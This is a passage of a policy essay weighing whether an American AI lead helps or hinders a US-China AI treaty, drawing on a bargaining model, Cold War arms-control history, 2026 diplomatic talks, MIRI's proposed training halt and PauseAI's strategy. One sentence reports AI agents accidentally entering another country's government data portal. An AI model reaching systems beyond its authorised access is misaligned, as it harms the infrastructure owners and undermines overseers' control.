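The model so far assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that the leader's chance is 0.8 today and both sides expect it to be 0.6 in two years. With racing costs of 0.1 each, both sides would accept a leader's share of 0.7 to 0.9 today but 0.5 to 0.7 in two years, so the ranges meet only at 0.7. The follower would later want to renegotiate any deal that gave the leader more than that, and no court could stop it. Higher racing costs make an agreement more durable. At 0.2 each, the ranges are 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0.8, and a share of 0.7 is acceptable to both sides both now and in two years.

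In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that expects to weaken may fight now because its rising rival cannot credibly promise to be moderate later. The equivalent in AI would be a leader that keeps racing, or tries to cripple its rival, because it doesn't trust any treaty to outlast its lead.

People disagree about whether the American lead will shrink. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think export controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable", a world in which China has very powerful AI, even if not equal to America's. Anthropic thinks the lead can compound, because more computing power lets labs run more experiments and find better algorithms. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

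A growing lead causes the same problem in reverse. If both sides expect p to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the follower has reason to doubt that the terms will last. In Anthropic's favourable future, the lead reinforces itself, and McGuire wants Beijing to see a "wide and rapidly expanding" gap. Beijing would then have reason to settle early, but also to doubt that Washington would keep to moderate terms once it was stronger.

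Brundage and Werner worry that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's rule, they might instead cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or concentrate their AI industry in one national champion. Brundage and Werner propose reassuring China's leaders that the United States doesn't mean to destabilise their authority, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's condition that coalition members reject AI-powered repression.

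A treaty could remove this problem by stopping whatever is changing the balance. If each side can check that the other has stopped, a halt to training more capable models would keep p close to its value on the day of signing, whereas an agreement to share safety tests would let the race continue. A halt therefore demands more of both sides, but it would be more stable in this respect.

### What makes room for a treaty

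In the earlier case, where each side loses 0.1 by racing and the treaty's joint losses are 0.25, the two sides fall 0.05 short of a deal. Better verification that cut the treaty's losses to 0.15 would leave 0.05 of room for a deal, as would evidence that convinced both governments of a 10% chance of catastrophe. Raising the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 would not change the shortfall.

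Export controls can make a treaty easier to reach because they raise the follower's cost of racing as well as lowering its chance of success. If that cost, c2, rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the range of acceptable terms grows from 0.5–0.7 to 0.5–0.8, and all the added terms favour the leader. But this works only if signing the treaty would end the controls. If China faced the same controls with or without a treaty, signing would not lower its costs. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, which gives up much of their bargaining value.

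A leading country can widen its lead by slowing the follower with export controls or by speeding up its own work. Both raise p, but faster work also brings dangerous models sooner and leaves less time to negotiate.

### The laggard that will not talk

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that people need to understand why adversaries negotiate at all before they work out how to enforce an agreement. Defenders of a lead have a good reply here, because the examples so far assume that both sides agree about p. Suppose the leader thinks its chance is 0.8 and the follower thinks it is 0.6. With racing costs of 0.1 each, the leader wants more than 0.7 and the follower will concede less than 0.7, so they cannot reach a deal. If the follower comes to agree that the leader's chance is 0.8, both sides would accept a deal that gives the leader between 0.7 and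 0.9.

This fits McGuire's view that Beijing believes it can close an eight-month gap. If he is right, China will not bargain seriously about its own AI until it expects to lose, and a longer lead might convince it that it will lose. He thinks China would then have little leverage but would be far more likely to keep its word, because it would fear detection and reprisal.

In the model, though, the follower's estimate has to change, and a larger lead is only one way to change it. The leader could also show more convincingly what it already has. That can be difficult because, as Fearon points out, states have an incentive to exaggerate their strength, and proving that strength may give the advantage away. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan could not simply announce that its army was better than the Russians thought, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

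AI companies can demonstrate some abilities without explaining how they achieved them. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to its Mythos Preview model by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. One analyst's reaction may not reflect the views of the Chinese leadership, and a frightened government might respond by racing harder.

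McGuire's own historical account also suggests that shared danger does more than a lead to bring about treaties, since he credits the first substantive American–Soviet nuclear agreements to the fear caused by the Cuban Missile Crisis. He reasonably considers waiting for an AI equivalent a gamble on disaster. But evidence short of a disaster might persuade both governments that racing is dangerous, and nobody needs to widen a lead to produce that evidence.

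### A treaty that gives up the lead

MIRI, where Soares works, has drafted the kind of agreement that countries would sign mainly because of the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the limit.

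To verify the treaty in MIRI's plan, the coalition would first locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and governments would check this partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. The plan uses export controls as well, but China would be in the agreement and the controls would apply to countries outside it.

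Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They accept both because they think racing is more dangerous. They also doubt that the lead would provide much time, since a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the U.S. paused without China. They think even five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

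The United States and China would begin as the only two members of the council that governs the agreement. If that equal standing means a share of about 0.5, a leader with a 0.6 chance of winning and a racing cost of 0.1 would be indifferent between signing and racing. At the same racing cost, a leader with a 0.8 chance would sign only if it believed that racing carried more than a 25% risk of catastrophe, again counting catastrophe as no worse than losing. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as estimating a risk of 10% to 25%. A bigger lead therefore makes the follower more willing to accept almost any terms, but the leader less willing to sign an equal treaty like MIRI's.

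Delaying negotiations to build a lead would also make a treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If governments spent two years building a lead before negotiating, inspectors would have to find chip clusters about one-ninth the size. Chips would also have spread to more places, and secret state facilities might exist by then. Strict export controls could offset part of this, because catching smuggled chips requires the same kind of tracking that a treaty would need.

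The weakness of MIRI's plan, as its drafters admit, is that neither government is worried enough to sign it. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger, but they can't say what would make leaders understand it. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, which would require little sacrifice from the leading country and give both governments practice in checking on each other.

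## What arms control and the US-China AI talks show about negotiating from strength

Governments have bargained over weapons for more than a century, often with one side ahead, so history offers some test of the claim that strength produces treaties. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), a book about President Nixon's negotiations with the Soviet Union, the historian John Maurer argues that Nixon's officials treated agreements as a way of competing. They accepted limits on the number of missiles, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and kept their freedom to improve the quality of weapons, where American technology was better.

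This explains how a strong state can get good terms. It does not show whether strength made a treaty more likely, because a study of signed treaties leaves out leaders whose offers never led to a treaty.

### The atomic monopoly, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

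Five days later, the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with states destroying their bombs first and then working out controls. A UN commission backed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians still argue about whether Baruch's terms were meant to be acceptable. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, gives reason to think that better terms would not have helped much. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, hurrying mainly because of the American monopoly. He also had little to gain from a plan that would open a closed country to foreign inspectors while letting the Americans keep their bombs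 temporarily and their knowledge of how to build them permanently.

### Battleships, 1922

Britain had the largest navy in 1921, but the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken it, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy to keep up. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped as well.

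The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60%, and he held out for it. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

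The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best early example of negotiating from strength, though American strength lay mostly in ships that were not yet finished. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes could threaten to win the naval race because everyone knew the United States had the shipyards and wealth to do it. But historians also stress that the American, British and Japanese governments all wanted to save money after the First World War, and that American voters and Senator William Borah were pressing for disarmament. Congress might well have refused to pay for the ships that Hughes gave up. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. In the meantime, the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

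### The test ban, 1963

The United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The two had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 but disagreed over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected the Americans of wanting to spy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided this dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Both countries kept testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing.

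Like McGuire, historians credit the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they also point to public anger about radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk and children's teeth, and to Khrushchev's quarrel with China. The American advantage in warheads, seven to one and at times greater, had not produced a treaty in the previous five years.

The lead did matter in Washington, where the Senate had to approve the treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the ban would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, since the United States had more experience with underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Being ahead made the treaty easier for the leading country to accept. Defenders of a lead in AI rarely mention this effect, which is different from pushing the follower to negotiate.

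### Missile defences, 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the standard example of a government using a bargaining chip, a weapon that it builds, or threatens to build, so that it can trade it away. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected President Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences, saying that defending one's people was hardly immoral. Nixon announced an American system called Safeguard in March 1969, and it survived in the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a tie. In May 1972 the two governments agreed to limit themselves to two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site.

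Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger argued that Moscow would have had no reason to make a deal if the Senate had rejected Safeguard. They may be right, because the Soviet Union had begun defending Moscow and had reason to fear a better American system. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) partly credits the agreement to scientists from both countries, who had met for years and warned that defences would drive each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders also wanted Washington to treat them as equals, and Nixon's visit to Beijing three months earlier had worried them.

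The United States could trade away its Safeguard missile defense system without losing much because so many Americans disliked it. It finished one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months after it became fully operational.

Nixon was less willing to trade another American advantage, the technology for putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. His negotiators offered to ban it only on terms, including inspections, that the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets soon mastered the technology and put it on larger missiles, and American officials worried in the later 1970s that their own silos had become vulnerable. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. If one side refuses to trade an advantage, it may be worth little a few years later because the other side has caught up.

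### Who gets the credit for 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in western Europe. NATO had nothing comparable on land there. In its dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to deploy 572 new American missiles from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side should have any. Soviet negotiators refused and walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

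Four years later the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished the whole class, largely on Reagan's terms. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and let each other's inspectors watch.

People who credit the Western missiles point to those terms. Moscow had offered much less before 1983, and afterwards it badly wanted the new missiles removed, since one of them, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The timing fits their argument less well, because deployment ended the talks, and by the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Soviet leaders had agreed to resume negotiating but had conceded little.

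In a 1991 article in *International Security*, Thomas Risse-Kappen gave more weight to the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev than to Western strength. Gorbachev at first insisted that any deal also restrict Reagan's planned missile defence system, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. He also made concessions without getting anything in return, such as a halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and a cut of 500,000 troops announced in 1988. He might therefore have cut the SS-20s even without Pershings in Germany, though it is hard to believe that he would have scrapped every SS-20.

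The peace movement brought millions onto the streets of western Europe but failed to stop the missiles from being deployed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, nevertheless gives it much of the credit for their later removal. West German Social Democrats and peace campaigners favored banning such missiles on both sides before Reagan proposed it, and some of his advisers liked the idea because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, Western governments could not easily back out of their own proposal. Western peace researchers had also influenced some of Gorbachev's advisers.

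These explanations are compatible. The missiles gave Gorbachev something to bargain for, he was willing to bargain, and campaigners had helped introduce the terms that were eventually agreed. If so, the missiles and the protests may have complemented each other, even though most of the protesters were trying to stop the missiles and most NATO governments thought the protesters were helping Moscow.

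Strength also got in the way of a larger deal. Reagan's supporters say that fear of his missile defence system brought Gorbachev to Reykjavik in October 1986, and they may be right. The two leaders nearly agreed there to abolish all their ballistic missiles, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine work on the system to the laboratory.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who was ahead | Direction of the lead | Result | What historians mainly credit |
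|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, the only country with the bomb | Shrinking | No agreement | Stalin's determination to have a bomb, and distrust on both sides |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships afloat, United States in ships being built | American lead growing | Fixed ratios, many ships scrapped | Cost, public pressure, the American building programme |
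| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | United States, in warheads | Shrinking | No tests except underground | Fear after Cuba, anger about fallout |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States in technology, Soviet Union in land-based missiles | Soviet numbers growing | Two defensive sites each | Safeguard, scientists' arguments, the Soviet wish for equality |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in missiles of this class | Shrinking once NATO deployed | The whole class abolished | Disputed: missiles, Gorbachev or protest |

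The size of the lead does not predict the result. The largest advantage in the table produced nothing, and NATO got its terms in 1987 after starting behind. Whether the lead was growing does not seem to matter much either.

A narrower pattern holds. In 1922, 1972 and 1987 the Americans gave up particular weapons that they had built or begun to build and that the other side wanted gone. Baruch offered to give up the bomb only at the end of a long process that the US government would largely control. Verification also mattered. Battleships are hard to hide, instruments can detect an atmospheric test from far away, and satellites can photograph large radars. Only the INF Treaty needed inspectors on the ground, and it took a Soviet leader as unusual as Gorbachev to let them in. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that deals fail when verifying compliance reveals too much.

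The pattern gives less support to McGuire's plan, in which China would eventually negotiate with little leverage. In all four treaties, the follower had something to withhold. Japan could have gone on building ships, and from the 1960s the Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities regardless of the warhead count. Five famous cases cannot establish a rule, though, and they all concern weapons that governments could count, whereas much of AI is software.

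### Bessent's explanation for the talks

In May 2026 President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two "AI superpowers" would start talking about how to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post, quotes him as saying that "wholesome discussions" were possible "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the Chinese would hold the same discussions if they were as far ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he added that Washington would put American best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world". This resembles Nixon's approach as Maurer describes it.

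Bessent's claim is about what would have happened otherwise, and the little evidence available does not favour it. McGuire, who wants the United States to have a longer lead, writes that the Chinese government had long sought a dialogue on AI safety. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when officials from the two countries met in Geneva. In McGuire's account, the Americans sent technical experts, who described the greatest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. The only substantive result that year was an agreement between President Biden and Xi that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States led in both years, so its lead cannot explain why the talks went further in 2026.

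The US lead in AI may explain why Washington was willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence about being ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve such discussions. McNamara made the same argument to the Senate, that a lead reassures the side that has it. In the same comments to AFP, reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

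The obvious alternative explanation is shared danger, and Bessent gave some evidence for it himself. In the CNBC interview, he described working with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could exploit. He worried that people outside either government would get hold of such models, which would threaten China too.

The May talks produced nothing at first. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything and that the advanced chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped.

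### One lead, two conclusions

In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US and Chinese officials held what both governments call their first AI dialogue. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, which were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, as Roytburg pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

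Late on 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for warning each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry's version of the agreement uses "AI".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is fair. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, before the test ban, and it limited no weapons. Each side gains from being able to explain an accident whether it is ahead or behind, so neither needs a lead to reach this kind of agreement.

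The channel does need details. Neither government had defined what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave an example of what the channel might be for. One country's AI agents could get into the other's sensitive infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's had got into an Australian government data portal, and it is unclear how either government could convince the other that this was not an attack.

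The day after the announcement, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the US lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Washington cited its lead as a reason to talk in May and to share less in September. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Trump seems to have meant sharing technology, and a government can warn a rival about accidents or compare ways of testing models without handing over models or chips. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, similarly describes American policy as managing risks jointly while keeping the US advantage.

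But Hughes got his treaty by giving up battleships, while Trump ruled out both slowing down and opening up, the main things China might want in exchange for limiting itself. If officials can cite being ahead to justify either talking or withholding, whichever they prefer, then being ahead isn't determining what they do.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a further condition, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That condition seems to rule out a treaty with inspectors and binding limits.

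Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School had offered an explanation for this reluctance a year earlier, in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025). The paper contrasts the Biden administration's view that a country could lead the AI race but not necessarily win it with the Trump administration's view that the race "can and should be won". Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." A country might sensibly trade a temporary lead in a race with no finish, but trading it away looks foolish if the race can be won.

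### China's reasons, as stated and as suspected

Chinese officials say they take part in the talks because the risks are shared. In China's account of the September summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). When they met again in November, he said that they should guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Global Times is a state newspaper, so this is the official position, which has been consistent.

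China's call for cooperation on AI comes with a complaint about access. Foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate more on science and AI, and he opposed treating everything as a matter of security or politics, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. Three days later, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

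McGuire thinks Beijing's real motive for a safety dialogue is access to technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Chinese delegation's conduct in 2024 and Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of these strategists believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. A government that drew this lesson from the 1972 and 1987 agreements would be wary of any offer from a stronger rival, and a bigger American lead would make it warier.

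China's trade negotiator leads its side of the AI talks, which is consistent with McGuire's suspicion, but this is weak evidence because the US treasury secretary leads the American side. The events of November are a slightly better test. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Beijing objected, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and asked for more communication on AI safety. If he had wanted only access to chips, this would have been a natural time to suspend the talks. He may also have stayed in the hope of better rules later, or to protect the trade truce, which had been extended only to January.

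### Would Beijing keep a treaty?

The most hostile view of AI arms control is that China wants limits on AI because it plans to break them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain overall by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. They compare this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War.

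The Cold War record gives them some support. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and in 1989 its own foreign minister admitted that a radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. But outsiders could spot a building-sized radar much more easily than germs in a laboratory, which suggests that detecting violations depends on what a treaty limits and how compliance is checked. Dodge and Hochberg think that meaningful verification is impossible for AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, leaving inspectors nothing to count. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section of the article that makes this case. Their objection is strong against a treaty on how people use AI but weaker against a limit on large training runs, because inspectors could count chips.

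Dodge and Hochberg agree with McGuire that China would cheat, but not about what it wants. They say that Beijing strongly prefers arms control because it is behind, whereas McGuire expects it to refuse real limits. The two sides may have different treaties in mind. A treaty that slowed the leader more than the follower would suit China, but one that froze the gap would not, and the reverse is true for Washington. Still, a follower will sometimes accept a treaty that protects the leader's position. McNamara could recommend the test ban to the Senate because he believed it would preserve an American advantage, and Khrushchev accepted it anyway.

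If the hawks are right, a longer lead does not remove the danger of cheating. McGuire would rely on American superiority to catch and deter violations, so the lead would substitute for trust. Dodge and Hochberg do not believe any deal would hold, and would use controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to stay ahead. Their aim is to win, so their position does not support the claim that strength makes treaties possible.

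### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than a hotline but would not impose any limits.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to other large operations. McGuire had predicted in the spring that both governments would not willingly forgo the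 advantages of AI together in any military capability other than nuclear weapons.

He may still turn out to be right. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. A country does not need to negotiate from strength to get a promise that requires little sacrifice and that nobody can verify.

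Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China to win, and reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. He made his "whoever wins" remark at the same press conference, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

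American officials had meanwhile given Beijing little to bargain for. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump wanted to sell China only older chips and said he would be content to sell none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. If so, access to American chips is already losing some of its value in negotiations, and it will lose more the longer Washington waits.

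The two governments had promised an exchange between officials in November. It was set for the 27th, to work out the details of cooperation, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. The presidents had met eight days earlier, so their next chance to approve anything the officials agreed would be the G20 summit in Miami in December. They were expected to meet there for the fourth time that year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

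## Whether the four claims can hold at the same time

Each claim so far has paired one strategy with another. Defending all the strategies together requires a stronger claim, that they can all work during the same few years without undermining one another. The fullest statement of that view comes from PauseAI. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described the field as a single system, using Bill Moyer's scheme, in which a movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others.

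### Moyer's four roles

The table sets PauseAI's casting beside the account of each role that Moyer gives in *The Four Roles of Social Activism*.

| Role | What the role involves | Who fills it in AI safety, according to PauseAI | How it goes wrong, according to Moyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Stands for widely shared values, so that the public accepts the movement | Members of the public who take the danger seriously, science communicators, experts such as Hinton, researchers who quit the labs | Believes whatever officials claim |
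| Change agent | Educates and organises the majority | PauseAI | Pursues a utopia or a single issue |
| Reformer | Gets solutions adopted through courts, legislatures and companies | Policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI | Comes to identify with officials instead of the movement |
| Rebel | Protests in public, sometimes by breaking the law without violence | Groups that build on general anger at AI | Uses any means, including violence |

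PauseAI fits the scheme less neatly than this suggests. Moyer counts rallies and marches as rebel work, and PauseAI is best known for its marches. Da Rui and Fournes reply that their marches are meant to show politicians how many voters care, and that the marchers aren't defying anyone. They have a practical reason to avoid the rebel label, since parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. They say the groups that need one another include radical activists who stretch the Overton window, but they are wary of the groups they cast as rebels. They seem to think the system needs a rebel role that they want to keep well away from.

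Two of the strategies have no obvious place in the scheme. Lab researchers appear in PauseAI's version only when they walk out. Those who stay might count as reformers, because Moyer's reformers can work through corporations, but PauseAI gives that role to policy groups. A government that keeps a lead in order to bargain is not part of a movement. So even if Moyer was right, his scheme supports only the claims that involve campaigners.

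The evidence for Moyer's model of how social movements succeed is thin. In 1977, 1,414 people were jailed for occupying the site of a planned nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In *The Movement Action Plan*, Moyer (1987) recalls going to speak to 45 of the organisers the following February. He expected them to be proud, but they thought they had failed because construction was continuing. He stayed up most of the night drafting a model of the stages that successful movements go through, and in the morning he used it to explain how well they were doing. He called it "only a theoretical model, built from past experience" and wrote that its purpose was to give activists hope.

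The organisers may well have been succeeding. The United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants its government had planned for, although rising costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were major reasons, and a reactor at Seabrook did eventually open. But the scheme treats despair as a normal stage on the way to success, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Moyer's later book applied it to five American movements. Speck (2001), in his review *Doing Democracy. The MAP Model for Organizing Social Movements*, had found the scheme useful in his own training work, but he thought the case studies were uneven and wanted some discussion of the scheme's limits. To test whether movements stall without one of the roles, someone would have to study failed movements as well as successful ones, and record which roles each had filled without knowing its outcome. Da Rui and Fournes fairly call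 the scheme a heuristic and not a law.

### The six pairs

If Moyer cannot settle the matter, the strategies have to be compatible with each other on the merits. Four claims give six pairs.

| Pair | How they help each other | How they conflict | Whether timing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning and inside work | Pressure lets safety staff ask for more | Staff have influence because their company is at the frontier, where campaigners want it to stop | Partly: staff stay until a line they have named in advance |
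| Campaigning and copying company practice into law | Worried voters make the law safer to vote for | A modest law may satisfy them | Partly: a modest law first, a strict one later |
| Campaigning and keeping a national lead | Worried voters make a treaty easier to sign | A pause by one country uses up its lead | Partly: the lead first, the pause later |
| Inside work and copying practice into law | Staff develop what the law then requires | Their employer may lobby against the law | No, because the employer's motive does not change |
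| Inside work and keeping a lead | Both need leading companies to stay ahead | What outside evaluators publish may help rivals | No, because secrets matter as long as there is a lead |
| Copying practice into law and keeping a lead | Audits at home give negotiators something to build on | Strict rules at home slow only the leader | Yes, if the strict rules start when a rival accepts them too |

A pause conflicts with keeping a lead less than it seems to, because PauseAI wants a treaty that binds everyone, and a joint halt would preserve a lead instead of using it up. Campaigners mostly accept that whoever slows down alone will be overtaken. At a protest of about 150 people outside OpenAI on 14 November, a former software engineer told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would move ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. But the conflict is real if one country pauses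 alone, and the safety case for a lead is about that kind of pause.

People who make that case propose building the lead first and then using it to pause. Suppose American companies are 24 months from systems that would be too dangerous to build without better safety methods, and Chinese companies are 36 months away. If the Americans stop just short of the danger point, they can pause for 12 months before China gets there. If they speed up by a third, they reach it after 18 months and can pause for 18. China still arrives in month 36, so the total time is the same. The Americans have only exchanged six months of work on weaker systems for six months of work on nearly dangerous ones. This might be a good trade if researchers learn much more from the stronger systems, but it is a bad one if Chinese companies copy what the Americans do and arrive sooner. Slowing China with export controls, by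 contrast, does add time before China reaches the danger point.

The order also depends on the leader recognising the danger point and stopping there. Trump has cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down. Da Rui and Fournes add that governments lose power over the labs as more public services depend on the labs' systems, so a country that waits for a long enough lead may no longer be able to use it to slow down.

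In the discussion under their essay, Charbel-Raphael said he would like a pause of at least a couple of years, but his minimum is easier: he wants governments to have the capacity to pause. Governments could develop inspection methods while the companies carry on, which would set the leader back very little. It is still unclear whether anyone would use those methods.

Campaigners and insiders disagree about whether people worried about AI should work at a frontier lab. PauseAI US, which is separate from the PauseAI that da Rui and Fournes represent, told volunteers at its 2026 conference in Washington that it does not work with the labs, because industry captures insiders too easily. One of its staff wrote that joining an AI company, even in sales or design, is morally wrong, especially for someone who sees a serious chance that it will destroy humanity.

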